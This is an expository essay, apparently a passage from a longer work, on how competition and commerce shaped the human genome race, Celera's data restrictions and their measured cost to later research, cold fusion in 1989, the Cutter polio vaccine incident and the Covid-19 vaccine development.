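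Xinwei She, Evan Eichler and colleagues (2004), in *Shotgun sequence assembly and recent segmental duplications within the human genome*, compared the duplications in Celera's shotgun assembly with those in the public reference. Celera's assembly failed to resolve duplications that were longer than 15,000 letters and more than 97 percent alike, and genes inside them were missing. The group, which included scientists from both sides of the earlier dispute, recommended shotgun sequencing for most of a genome and clone-based sequencing for the duplicated parts.

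This supports the HGP's original caution about repeats, though the problem was limited to a narrower set of sequences than the critics of 1996 had feared. Celera got the order right despite the ordinary repeats scattered through the genome, but its method failed on long, recent duplications. More speed or money would not have helped much, because two nearly identical copies would still have looked like one even at tenfold coverage.

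### What racing did to the drafts

The rush lowered the quality of what people could use in 2001. In *Stable in a Genome of Instability*, Eichler told Gitschier that until 1998 the public project had worked "methodically, slowly", clone by clone, with each group responsible for its own region. The decision to produce a draft first ended that routine and forced the St. Louis laboratory to complete its map of the clones much sooner than planned.

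The disorder in the public draft followed directly from that decision. The HGP read most draft clones only three to five times over, which left each in about 20 unordered pieces. Under the old plan, laboratories would have taken each clone to finished sequence before counting it as done. They would have produced less sequence by 2000, but it would have been better ordered and had fewer gaps.

Celera also took a shortcut by stopping at half its planned coverage, though it is less clear that racing was the reason. Stopping there saved time and money, and the HGP's free data made the other half less necessary. A company with no rival but the same access to public data might have done the same. Without that data, Celera could hardly have published a comparable genome in early 2001 with the software it then had, however much it hurried.

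The geneticist Philip Green rejected the common view that Celera's competition had been good for the genome project. In a commentary quoted in Maher's *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*, he wrote that competition had "the downside of encouraging shortcuts that may compromise the ultimate result." Competition did lead to shortcuts, but they largely did not compromise the final result. When the HGP declared itself complete, the cancer geneticist Bert Vogelstein told Genome Biology (2003) that the genome was certainly more finished than when it had first been called finished. By then, the project had covered 99 percent of the readable genome to its own accuracy standard.

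The draft did little lasting harm because the HGP could build on it. Laboratories improved a draft clone by adding reads and closing the gaps, whereas a crystallographer improving on a rushed structure has to begin again. The public funders had also committed to a finished sequence, and they kept paying after the ceremonies.

Celera had no comparable reason to continue. Finishing was expensive, and a company selling access to the genome could expect little return on it when the HGP was going to give the finished sequence away. Rivalry helps to explain why both sides published drafts, but the different aims of their funders better explain why only the HGP went on to finish. If the HGP had given up when Venter suggested that it sequence the mouse instead, the first usable human genome might have remained a draft for much longer.

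The contest for credit also made both sides less accurate in describing their work. Celera presented a mixture of its own and public data as a success for the whole-genome shotgun. The Sanger Institute declared the method a failure when nobody had published a test of it. Checking the sequences against a common reference took until 2004. Had Celera released its reads, other groups could have done it in 2001, so here secrecy prolonged a dispute about quality. (Celera's licence terms are a separate matter from its accuracy.)

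### The gaps that lasted until 2022

The 8 percent of the genome missing from the finished sequence included the short arms of five chromosomes and the centromeres, the narrow regions where a chromosome's two copies are joined before a cell divides. Both contain long runs of nearly identical repeats. In some runs, the repeated unit is 45,000 letters long and encodes part of the machinery that cells use to make proteins.

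Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, filled these regions for every chromosome except the Y, which followed a year later. They added nearly 200 million letters, containing 99 genes predicted to make proteins. They estimated about one error in 10 million letters, a thousand times fewer than the HGP's standard allowed.

The older methods had failed because reads of about 500 letters are far too short to show which copy of a long repeat they came from, and because repetitive human DNA is often hard to clone in bacteria, so the HGP's clones under-represented it. By about 2020, one kind of machine could read 20,000 letters at a time with an error rate of 0.1 percent, and another could read more than 100,000 letters but made more mistakes. Nurk and colleagues used the accurate reads to tell similar copies apart and the longer reads to span repeats where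 the order of the sequence was still uncertain.

They also chose an unusual cell line whose two sets of chromosomes are almost identical. In ordinary cells, a program has to decide whether two slightly different sequences are copies at different places in the genome or the two parents' versions of the same place. This cell line largely removed that problem.

The method that completed the genome was a form of whole-genome shotgun sequencing, and Gene Myers, who had proposed using that approach on human DNA in 1996, was a co-author. Researchers checked the new assembly against 647 clones already sequenced from the same cell line. All but three matched almost perfectly, and those three contained errors themselves. The reads that made the method work on long repeats did not exist in 1998, so its later success doesn't show that the HGP should have adopted Celera's approach then.

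Some defects besides missing repeats survived in the reference. Taylor and colleagues report that the 2022 sequence also corrected about 30 million letters of faulty sequence. In places, the old reference had merged two copies of a duplication into one, so small differences between the copies looked like genetic variation in everyone tested. This interfered with the study of hundreds of protein-coding genes, some of them medically important. Other gaps persisted because the HGP had assembled its reference from several people's DNA, and the sequences on either side of a gap did not always fit together.

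A slower HGP might have avoided some of these faults, but haste probably doesn't explain most of the missing 8 percent. Scientists kept improving the reference for nearly two decades after the race ended, yet made little progress on the largest gaps until long-read sequencing became available.

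## Who could use the genome data, and what restrictions cost

In February 2001, researchers could choose between two drafts of the human genome that were similarly accurate but had very different terms of use. Anyone could copy the public draft, resell it or build it into another database. Celera's draft was also free to view, but users first had to accept a contract, and companies had to pay if they wanted to make money from what they found.

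### What users had to agree to

The free release that Venter had promised Congress was to come with "no restrictions on how scientists can use this data". He wanted only the protection that European law already gave against competitors who copied a database and sold it. American law offered no equivalent, because the Supreme Court had ruled that hard work alone does not create a copyright in a collection of facts. If Celera had put its sequence in GenBank, a rival could have started selling it the next day. The company therefore relied on contracts, which bind only the people who sign them, so above all it had to stop signers from passing the data on.

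California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online* lists the terms that Celera and the journal *Science* announced shortly before the paper came out. Academics who registered and promised not to give the data to competing database companies could download a limited amount each week. To get the full sequence on disc, they also needed a senior university official's signature. They could publish their discoveries, patent them and license them to companies. Company scientists could look at the data but not use them commercially.

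The weekly download limit was one million letters. A typical gene is about 17,000 letters long, so this was plenty for a biologist who studied a few genes. Downloading the whole genome would have taken more than 50 years at that rate, so anyone who wanted to analyse all of it needed the disc.

Paying customers got the sequence along with software, notes on what the genes did and data on other species. Williams cites reports that drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, while universities paid between $7,500 and $15,000 for each laboratory. Venter compared this arrangement to a newspaper subscription, which nobody regards as keeping the news secret. Customers were mostly paying for earlier access. Venter said the first drug companies signed up knowing that the data would be public within two years anyway, but "they didn't want to wait for it."

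### The argument over the paper in *Science*

*Science* told its authors to deposit sequences "with the appropriate data bank", which for DNA everyone took to mean GenBank or its European and Japanese partners. In December 2000, the journal agreed to consider Celera's paper with the data on the company's website instead.

Sean Eddy, a computational biologist in St. Louis, and his colleague Ewan Birney at the European Bioinformatics Institute urged researchers to protest. Birney (2000) circulated their letter as *An open letter to bioinformatics researchers*. They defended Celera's right to sell its data or keep them secret, but objected to the journal giving Celera credit for a scientific paper without requiring the disclosure that other scientists give in return.

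They also objected on practical grounds, because their field compares large numbers of sequences, looking for unexpected similarities. In one early success, Russell Doolittle discovered that a cancer gene in a virus resembled a normal gene involved in cell growth. He could do this only because he had collected published sequences in one place. If every company set its own terms, a researcher would have to search many websites under many contracts. Publishing a large analysis also often means publishing much of the sequence behind it, which Celera might call redistribution. Eddy and Birney could not imagine the company letting them add its data to Pfam, a free database of protein families.

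Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, thought the data would probably stay inaccessible without the agreement with Celera. He said the agreement fully met the journal's policy because other scientists could get the data for free and check the paper's conclusions. *Science* would also keep a complete copy in case Celera later changed the terms.

Others were less sure. Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, first welcomed the agreement as a way to persuade more companies to release data, but within days he told Smaglik (2000) that the terms for company scientists looked unworkable. Harold Varmus, a former head of the NIH who had advised *Science* on the terms, asked what would happen when an academic wanted to publish a result without all the data. Birney himself conceded that the deal was "palatable for single gene biology".

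Kennedy had a reasonable case on access, since many biologists could use Celera data that they would not have had if the company had published nothing. His case on checking was weaker, because the agreement did not give outsiders the sequencing reads they needed to test Celera's assembly.

The exception also had consequences for other papers. Sulston said it was the reason the HGP published in *Nature* instead of alongside Celera, according to the Progress Educational Trust. The editors of *Genome Research* announced that they would still insist on a public database. Kennedy called the Celera deal "an aberration" in Russo's *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, but would not promise never to repeat it. In April 2002, *Science* did repeat it, for the rice genome of the agricultural company Syngenta, as reported in Moore's *Publication with a pinch of privatisation*. So the critics were right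 to fear a precedent, though restricted genomes never became normal in the journals. (A similar argument broke out in 2024, when *Nature* published AlphaFold 3, an AI model for predicting molecular structures, without its code.)

### The end of the subscription business

*Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information* (Pollack, 2005) reports that Celera had about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions as subscribers at its peak. Its revenue reached $121 million in the year to June 2002. But every month the HGP gave away more of what Celera was selling. In 2002, the company ousted Venter and turned to developing drugs. For the year to June 2005, it expected revenue of only about $30 million, mainly because customers had let their subscriptions expire.

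In April 2005, Celera announced that it would close the service and make public its data on humans, mice and rats, about 30 billion letters. Much of the human sequence duplicated what was already in GenBank. The rodent data were more useful, because Celera had sequenced strains that public laboratories had not. Celera kept back some newer data that it was using to develop diagnostic tests.

Collins told Agres, in *Dueling Databases*, that he would be surprised if any company again planned to rely on subscriptions to this kind of basic data for its income. Celera's sister company, Applied Biosystems, now had a commercial reason to prefer openness, because it sold tests for particular genetic variants and its managers hoped that researchers with free data would order more of them. Venter said that he strongly favoured the release and recommended it to other companies whose genome data had "little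 or no commercial value". Releasing data is easiest for a company at that stage, and by the time Celera did so, its restrictions had affected research for several years.

### Measuring the effect on research

Williams measured that effect gene by gene. She used Istrail and colleagues' comparison of the two drafts to identify the genes Celera had sequenced before the HGP. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were available only on Celera's terms for up to two years, until the HGP sequenced them in 2002 or 2003. She then counted what scientists had done with each gene by 2009, using one database of papers linking genes to diseases and other traits and another of laboratories offering genetic tests.

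The simplest comparison is with the 2,851 other genes that became available in the same year, 2001.

| | Celera's genes | Other genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% |
| A firmly established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Williams calculates that if scientists had worked on Celera's genes as much as on the others, there would have been about 1,400 more publications and 40 more genes with a diagnostic test.

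Celera's genes may just have been less interesting, though. Some public laboratories had started with genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease, leaving Celera with less promising ones. Scientists had published less about Celera's genes even before 2001. When Williams adjusted for these earlier papers, the gap in later publications shrank from 0.88 per gene to 0.33, so nearly two-thirds of it seems to have come from which genes Celera got. The gap in diagnostic tests shrank less, from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

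She summarises the adjusted results as a 20 to 30 percent reduction, but they vary more widely. Compared with the average for all genes, the shortfall is 12 to 15 percent for publications, about 22 percent for diagnostic tests and 28 to 35 percent for having any known link to a trait.

### Two checks on the comparison

A gene's earlier papers don't fully show how promising it is, so Williams also compared each gene with itself before and after Celera lost control of it. While Celera controlled a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers on it per year, which is a lot when the average gene had only 0.24. They were also 8 percentage points less likely to have linked it to a trait. Publications jumped in the first year after the gene became public and stayed at the higher level. If scientists had merely been holding papers back until the restrictions ended, publications should have jumped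 and then fallen.

Part of that jump might have happened anyway, because it takes time to study a newly sequenced gene and publish the results. In the other check, Williams largely avoided this problem by looking only at Celera's genes, all released in 2001. The HGP sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. The number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict which year the HGP sequenced it, so the order was close to random.

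Research on each group of genes increased in the year the group became public. After that, the two groups had similar numbers of new publications, but the genes that became public later were still less likely to have a known link to a trait years afterward. The results are consistent with each extra year under Celera's terms delaying research on a gene by one year, with no later catch-up.

A rough calculation suggests this fits the other estimates. If we count one year for the first group and two for the second, Celera controlled its genes for an average of 1.4 years. Losing 1.4 years of work out of nine would be a reduction of about 15 percent, close to the adjusted figure for publications.

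### Why buyers and sellers did not simply make a deal

Williams suggests several reasons why drug companies often failed to agree with Celera on a price for developing tests based on its genes. In theory, some price would have left both companies better off on any worthwhile project, so the restrictions need not have stopped it. But Celera did not know what a test would cost to develop, so it might ask for too much. To negotiate at all, the other company had to reveal its idea to Celera, which developed tests of its own. And companies usually negotiated licences after they had spent the research money, when they could no longer threaten to drop the project.

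Academics had formal permission to use the data, but some weren't sure what the contract allowed. One scientist told Williams that she didn't know whether she could share the data with her graduate students. Others hoped to turn their findings into products, which made it unclear where academic work ended and commercial work began. Celera had also applied for patents on many genes, and nobody knew in 2001 how many it would get.

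### What the estimate leaves out

Williams leaves out any benefit of having the genome sooner, and also cannot tell how much of the research disappeared and how much moved to other genes. A scientist who avoided a Celera gene may have studied a public one instead. The comparison would then overstate the loss, because it counts the same project as missing from the Celera genes and present among the public ones. The actual loss would be the difference in value between the project she chose and the one she would have preferred.

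We can also learn little from the study about drugs, which usually take longer to develop than the nine years it covers, or about work that Celera's subscribers did privately. These companies paid millions of dollars for early access and presumably used it. Any results they kept to themselves would not appear among the publications, though the count of diagnostic tests should include any they sold.

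### Why patents on genes may have mattered less

Some years later, Williams studied gene patents with the economist Bhaven Sampat and reached a different result. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, matched the sequences in US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison would have made patents look good for research. (The bias for Celera's genes ran the other way.)

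To get around this, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some examiners are more lenient than others, so whether an applicant gets a patent depends partly on luck. By both methods, gene patents had no important effect on later research and products on average.

The two findings can both be right, because a patent and a database contract restrict different things. A patent has to describe the invention publicly, so anyone can read the sequence and start work on it without signing anything. The owner then has to find out and object. Celera's users had to accept its terms before they saw any data.

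University scientists also tend to ignore patents. John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed about 400 academic biomedical researchers for a 2005 paper. Only about 1 percent said that someone else's patent had delayed or changed a project, and none had abandoned a project because of one. Getting materials from other people was a much bigger problem. Nearly a fifth of the researchers had not received the materials they had most recently requested, such as cell lines or reagents.

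The patent study cannot detect every effect of patents. Genes in rejected applications also spent years under pending ones, so if the mere possibility of a patent discouraged research, it would have done so equally in both groups. An average can also hide severe effects on a few genes whose patent owners enforced their rights. *Continental drift*, an article on patents and European testing laboratories, cites a 2001 survey in which 53 percent of US laboratories had decided against developing or performing a genetic test because of a patent. Clinical laboratories sell tests openly, so patent owners can find them more easily than they can find academic researchers.

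### DuPont's mice

Another study examined restrictions that ended while research was under way. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on the OncoMouse, which Harvard scientists had engineered to develop cancer, and on Cre-lox, a technique for switching off a gene in chosen tissues. Academics could use the mice only under licences in which DuPont limited sharing and claimed a stake in future products. The NIH negotiated easier terms for academics in 1998 and 1999.

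*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared citations to the papers that introduced these mice with citations to papers on mice the agreements did not affect. In the version of the study that Williams cites, citations to the affected papers rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to the others after the change. The growth came largely from more varied lines of research. According to the abstract of the published version, new researchers also entered the field.

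Scientists created no fewer new engineered mice after DuPont loosened its terms, according to the same abstract. This is relevant to the usual defence of exclusive rights, that nobody would do the original work without them. But academics had made many of these mice to use in their own research and to get credit for publishing them. A company that has to raise hundreds of millions of dollars from investors might well respond differently.

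DuPont's case involved patents, yet the effect was about as large as the one Williams found for Celera. This is probably because both companies made researchers sign an agreement before they could get what they needed. The similarity supports the idea that controlling access harms follow-on research more than a patent alone does.

### Whether commerce or competition makes scientists secretive

Scientists with nothing to sell also withhold data. In 2002, Eric Campbell and colleagues published a survey of US university scientists that included 1,240 geneticists. Of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind a published paper, 47 percent had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Over a quarter of all the geneticists had been unable to confirm published work because they lacked the data. Only 12 percent admitted to refusing a request themselves.

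Those who had refused could give more than one reason. Eighty percent cited the effort involved, 64 percent cited protecting a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53 percent cited protecting their own. About a quarter mentioned obligations to an industrial sponsor, and about a fifth mentioned the commercial value of the results. Competition for credit was therefore a much more common motive than money. But most academics have no industrial sponsor and no product to protect, so commerce could still strongly affect those who do.

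An earlier survey by David Blumenthal, Campbell and others (1997) suggests that commercialising research has a strong effect on openness. About a fifth of 2,167 life scientists had delayed publishing results by more than six months, for reasons that included filing a patent and protecting a scientific lead. The odds of a delay were about three times as high among scientists who were commercialising their research, but only a third higher among those with research ties to a company. The odds of having refused to share results more than doubled among scientists who were commercialising their research, and also among those working on projects similar to the Human Genome Project, a crowded field where they had good reason to fear being scooped.

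Later surveys also found evidence of both causes. In a more detailed analysis of refusals in 2007, Walsh, Cohen and Cho found that scientists were more likely to refuse a request if they faced more scientific competition or had a history of commercial activity. Whether the material was patented made little difference. Dirk Czarnitzki and colleagues surveyed 837 German scientists and found that those with industry sponsors were twice as likely as others to refuse requests. Outside funding in general had no such effect, which suggests that the refusals reflect the sponsor's interests and not just the kind of successful scientist who attracts money.

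None of these surveys randomly assigned sponsors or rivals. Companies prefer to fund promising fields, which also attract the most competitors, so some of the apparent effect of commerce may come from competition. Comparisons over time have a similar problem. John Walsh and Wei Hong compared surveys from 1966 and 1998 and found that scientists had become less willing to discuss unfinished work, especially in experimental biology. Walsh and Hong linked the change mainly to competition, but biology had also become far more commercial over that period.

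Jerry Thursby and colleagues asked a broader group, 7,103 university researchers in nine fields, whether they disclosed results before publication. Their 2018 paper reports that most did in all but two fields. Differences in what researchers believed about competition, commerce and the norms of their field accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in disclosure between fields. Competition led some researchers, particularly in fields that rely on formulas, to announce results early to warn others off the exact problem they were working on.

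## Cold fusion and vaccines as tests of rigour and safety

The genome race mostly harmed other scientists, who got rougher data or had to sign a contract to see it. Haste can do more harm when the result is a supposed new source of energy or a vaccine given to healthy children.

### Two laboratories in Utah

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fusion, which powers the sun, joins small atomic nuclei into larger ones and releases millions of times more energy per reaction than burning fuel. Pons and Fleischmann had run an electric current through palladium in heavy water, whose hydrogen is a heavier form called deuterium. They said the jar gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

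Their rival, the physicist Steven Jones, worked 50 miles away at Brigham Young University. He had been looking for fusion in metals since 1986, using a sensitive detector for the neutrons that fusion releases. In September 1988, the Department of Energy chose him to review a funding proposal from Pons and Fleischmann, according to the timeline in Krivit (2006), a presentation sympathetic to cold fusion. The two sides tried to collaborate but ended up in a dispute over credit and patents. Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024) reports that they had agreed to submit their papers on the same day, but Pons and Fleischmann sent theirs early.

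Accounts of the press conference stress different motives. Axios cites the sociologist Bart Simon, who wrote that university administrators staged it to protect patent claims they had made earlier that month. Time's *Fusion Illusion?* attributes it at least partly to Jones, who was close to making his own announcement. In a book described in Deseret News' *Book keeps heat on cold fusion debate*, the journalist Gary Taubes argues that perceived competition from Jones led the chemists to announce before they had solid data. These motives reinforced each other, because the university's patent claims gave it more to lose if Jones announced first. Cold fusion was both a commercial race and a race for priority, and the evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

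### The missing neutrons

A simple calculation should have worried Pons and Fleischmann. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release an average of 3.65 million electronvolts, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so each watt of heat (one joule per second) requires about 1.7 trillion fusions per second. Roughly half of those fusions should produce a neutron. According to the Energy Research Advisory Board's report to the Department of Energy, *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the two chemists reported a billion times too few neutrons. The expected number would have seriously endangered anyone standing near the cell.

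They had also not completed some basic comparisons. Ordinary water contains very little deuterium, so a cell filled with it should produce almost no fusion. In a letter of 6 June, more than ten weeks after the announcement, Fleischmann wrote that he could not yet comment on their work with ordinary water. As far as he knew, nobody had compared how much tritium, another product of fusion, built up in ordinary and heavy water.

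By Krivit's dates, a journal accepted their paper 11 days after receiving it and one day before the press conference. The peer review did not test whether anyone else could get the same result.

### How other laboratories checked the claim

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) started its first cell the next day. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), in Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science, describes chemists guessing at the recipe from a newspaper story. They got the liquid wrong several times before a copy of the paper, faxed many times over, reached them about a week later. In April, they spent a night casting palladium because of a false rumour that the metal had to be cast. To copy the cell's design, they studied press photographs, using Pons's finger for scale.

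Researchers at Caltech had a neutron detector about 100,000 times as sensitive as Utah's, and it found nothing. They also measured different temperatures in different parts of their copy of the Utah cell, which was a serious problem because the Utah method turned small temperature differences into large calculated amounts of heat. The Caltech chemist Nathan Lewis worked backwards from the published paper and found that its biggest heat outputs had been calculated rather than measured.

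Lewis presented these results to the American Physical Society on 1 May, 39 days after the announcement. By June, Physics Today was reporting that negative results outnumbered positive ones and that Pons had admitted errors in the neutron data. The federal panel's draft report in July found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source (Los Angeles Times, *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*). Its final report in November called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive", but added that nobody had yet disproved every observation. The Department of Energy commissioned another review in 2004 (Greco, 2021, *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*), and it came to much the same conclusion.

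Scientists corrected this mistake quickly, partly because the equipment was cheap and the claim was so important that hundreds of people wanted to test it. Secrecy about the method made the correction slower and more expensive. The panel estimated that American laboratories had spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion experiments. Few results attract so much attention, so an ordinary mistake could go uncorrected for much longer.

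### The argument for investing before the science was settled

On 26 April, Pons, Fleischmann and the university's president, Chase Peterson, asked Congress for help. *Recent Developments in Fusion Energy Research* (1989), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's record of the hearing, shows how competition became a reason not to wait for confirmation. Peterson wanted about $25 million in federal money for a research centre. He said the country might have to start on engineering and commercial development, the first and second floors, while still laying "the basement of scientific confirmation".

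Ira Magaziner, a business consultant who advised the university without charge, argued that the country would lose a few million dollars if the science turned out to be wrong within a year. If it was right and America waited, he said, Japan or Europe might capture an industry worth up to a hundred billion dollars.

The arithmetic is reasonable, since a $25 million bet on a $10 billion gain pays off on average if the chance of success is above 1 in 400. But Magaziner compared investing at once only with falling far behind, and Congress could also have waited a short time for better evidence. Jones, who testified later that day, asked for "at least a couple of months". A delay that short would have made little difference to an industry that Fleischmann himself expected to take 10 to 20 years to develop.

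Jones had faced a similar choice in 1982, when his group achieved a limited kind of break-even with a different form of cold fusion. Their laboratory planned a press conference, but agreed to wait for peer review when the scientists asked. It also shelved plans to ask for a large federal research centre. Jones told the committee he was glad, because an announcement would have led the public to expect commercial power soon. In 1989, he reported neutrons at a level that implied about a trillionth of the energy Utah claimed. Later experiments cast doubt on even those neutrons, despite his caution, but nobody was likely to build an industry on such a small effect.

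The hearing also made Utah's critics less patient. Caltech had intended to publish a peer-reviewed paper before speaking publicly, but dropped the plan when the committee seemed receptive to Peterson's request. The federal panel then advised against a special centre. The University of Utah's own institute, set up with $4.5 million, closed in 1991. The Christian Science Monitor's *Epitaph Written to Cold-Fusion Follies* blamed both a "greedy pursuit of patent rights" and the angry reaction of sceptics.

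### The polio vaccine in 1954

Jonas Salk made his polio vaccine by treating the virus with formaldehyde until it could no longer cause disease but still prompted the body to make antibodies. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, paid for a 1954 field trial involving 1.8 million Americans, according to Kurlander and Juhl (2020), who made a documentary about it. Drug companies produced the vaccine.

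Before the trial, the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories each tested every lot. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records that, of the first six lots the government laboratory tested, two contained live virus and two more failed the manufacturers' own tests. The charity's advisers delayed the trial by four weeks and let it proceed after ten more lots had passed and Salk had given commercially made vaccine to about 7,500 children. To reduce variation, the charity then used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter Laboratories, a smaller manufacturer in California, had also made lots that passed, but the trial did not include them.

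In August 1954, before anyone knew the results, the charity ordered up to 27 million cubic centimetres of vaccine from five companies to keep them in production.

### What went wrong at Cutter

On 12 April 1955, scientists announced that the vaccine was safe and effective, and the government licensed six manufacturers the same day. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the speed to political pressure. The government released most lots after reading the manufacturers' production and testing records. It had finished its own tissue-culture tests for live virus on only about half the lots, and its monkey tests on only six lots.

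Within two weeks, children who had received Cutter's vaccine developed polio, often with paralysis beginning in the injected limb. Cutter recalled the vaccine on 27 April, and on 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending the whole programme. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall (1955), in *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases linked to Cutter's vaccine, about three-quarters of them paralytic, and 11 deaths. Only 79 of the patients had received the vaccine; 105 were relatives of vaccinated children, and 20 were other people in their communities.

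Many more people had mild infections that nobody recorded, so the total number of infections is much less certain than the number of serious cases. Georgia Bio's *Covid-19 vaccine safety and the public trust* gives a figure of 40,000 polio infections, while DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* estimates 200,000.

Time reported that the official investigation found live virus in six of Cutter's lots and blamed "inadequate inactivation", but could not establish exactly how it had happened. Later accounts are more specific. The American Association of Immunologists' *Polio Vaccine* (2026) says that cell debris shielded some of the virus from the treatment.

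The tests then missed it. Suppose a lot of 100 litres, about 100,000 doses, contains one infectious particle per litre, scattered at random. A test of half a litre misses them all with probability e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. A test of three litres misses them with probability e^(−3), or 5 percent. With the smaller sample, a lot that could infect about 100 people is therefore more likely to pass than fail. (The numbers are illustrative, but the Public Health Service did conclude that the tests needed larger samples.)

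The companies' records also left out lots that they had discarded, which could hide a faulty process. Suppose a company makes 20 lots, eight of them contain live virus, and the test catches three-quarters of those. The company throws away six lots and submits 14 with perfect records, two of which are dangerous. The six failures would make an inspector suspect the process, but the inspector sees only the 14 perfect records. When investigators saw all the manufacturers' results, they found that live virus had "not infrequently" survived beyond the point where the treatment should have killed it.

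### Commercial pressure or weak regulation

The manufacturers had money at stake, since every week of delay postponed sales of vaccine they had already made. Salk's vaccine had no patent, so they were racing to supply a product that several companies could sell.

If commercial pressure were enough to explain the disaster, the other companies' vaccines should have caused similar outbreaks. The figures below, from the Public Health Service's June report, cover vaccinated people who developed polio between 20 April and 21 May.

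| Manufacturer | People vaccinated | Polio cases | Paralytic cases | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 409,000 | 69 | 59 | 17 |
| Eli Lilly | 2,514,000 | 29 | 10 | 1 |
| Wyeth | 776,000 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Parke Davis | 1,234,000 | 2 | 2 | Under 1 |
| Pitman-Moore | 461,000 | 2 | 0 | Under 1 |

Some of these children would have caught polio anyway. At the normal rate for the season, there would have been about five cases among children who received Cutter's vaccine in the school clinics, but there were 35. Among those who received Eli Lilly's vaccine, there were 29 cases, against 24 expected.

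One lot from Wyeth also came under suspicion. Langmuir and colleagues thought the cases linked to it were unlikely to be a coincidence, although repeated tests found no live virus. *Epidemiological indicators* attributes 37 cases to Wyeth and says that the report on them remained confidential. Wyeth therefore probably had a problem too, though Cutter's was far worse.

The comparison over time is more informative about regulation. The companies had a commercial interest in selling vaccine throughout, but the checks changed twice. In 1954, independent laboratories tested every lot and found contaminated ones, which delayed the trial. In April 1955, the government relied mainly on paperwork, and children became paralysed. From mid-May, it released vaccine only under stricter tests, and by November Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any lot released under the new rules. The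 companies had also learned from the disaster and had good reason to be more careful, so the stricter tests may not fully explain the improvement.

It is hard to show that Cutter knowingly compromised safety to beat a rival. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's history of the episode, lists several causes, including a treatment that the manufacturers did not fully understand. In 1958, a California jury found that Cutter had not been negligent, but held it liable for selling a vaccine that caused polio. Commercial and political pressure made everyone want to start quickly, but weak checks allowed a dangerous product through.

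### Covid-19 vaccines under contract

In 2020, companies raced to make a Covid-19 vaccine with far more money at stake. The US government agreed in July to pay Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, and made a similar deal with Moderna in August. These contracts resembled the polio charity's order of 1954, so buying doses in advance cannot by itself explain why the polio vaccine went wrong.

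Pfizer's contract required payment only after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised the vaccine and the company had delivered the doses, so speed alone earned Pfizer nothing under the contract.

The companies saved time by overlapping stages they would normally have carried out in sequence. They prepared large trials while still analysing small ones, and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. This was Peterson's plan of building the upper floors before the basement was finished, except that regulators had to review the vaccines before the public could receive them. If a company makes $1 billion worth of vaccine with an even chance of success, it can expect to waste $500 million, but manufacturing early exposes no patient to extra risk.

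Covid-19 vaccine makers kept the large final-stage trials. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. Of the 170 who caught Covid-19 in the main analysis, 162 were in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Moderna's trial, with about 30,000 people, recorded 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Outside monitoring boards, but not the companies, could see who had received what. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson each paused their trials when a participant became ill, even though rivals were ahead of them.

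The FDA came under political pressure too. President Trump had spoken of having a vaccine before the election on 3 November. In September, the FDA wanted to require about two months of safety data after the last dose for at least half the participants, which made approval before the election very unlikely. The White House held the rule up for about two weeks, until the FDA published it in papers for its outside advisers. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, after those advisers had debated the data in public.

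### Russia's early approval

Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, before the final-stage trial had begun. The earlier trials had included 76 people. If nobody in a group of n people has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one case more than 95 percent of the time. That limit is about one in 25 for 76 people, and about one in 7,000 for the roughly 22,000 people who received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial.

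The Russian health ministry approved Sputnik V in August 2020, before the vaccine had been through a large-scale trial, the most important check on its safety and efficacy. The Gamaleya Institute, which developed the vaccine, belongs to the same ministry. The main prize was national prestige, and the vaccine was named after the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched ahead of the United States in 1957. A state investment fund also hoped to sell the vaccine abroad. The case shows that a developer can skip this check even when it isn't a private company. American companies with billions of dollars at stake were still recruiting volunteers for their own large-scale trials that month.

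Sputnik V seems to have worked. In February 2021, *The Lancet* published interim results from the final-stage trial that put its efficacy at 91.6 percent, although outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data and asked for the full dataset without success. Russia had still taken a gamble, because nobody could have known the previous August that the vaccine would work.

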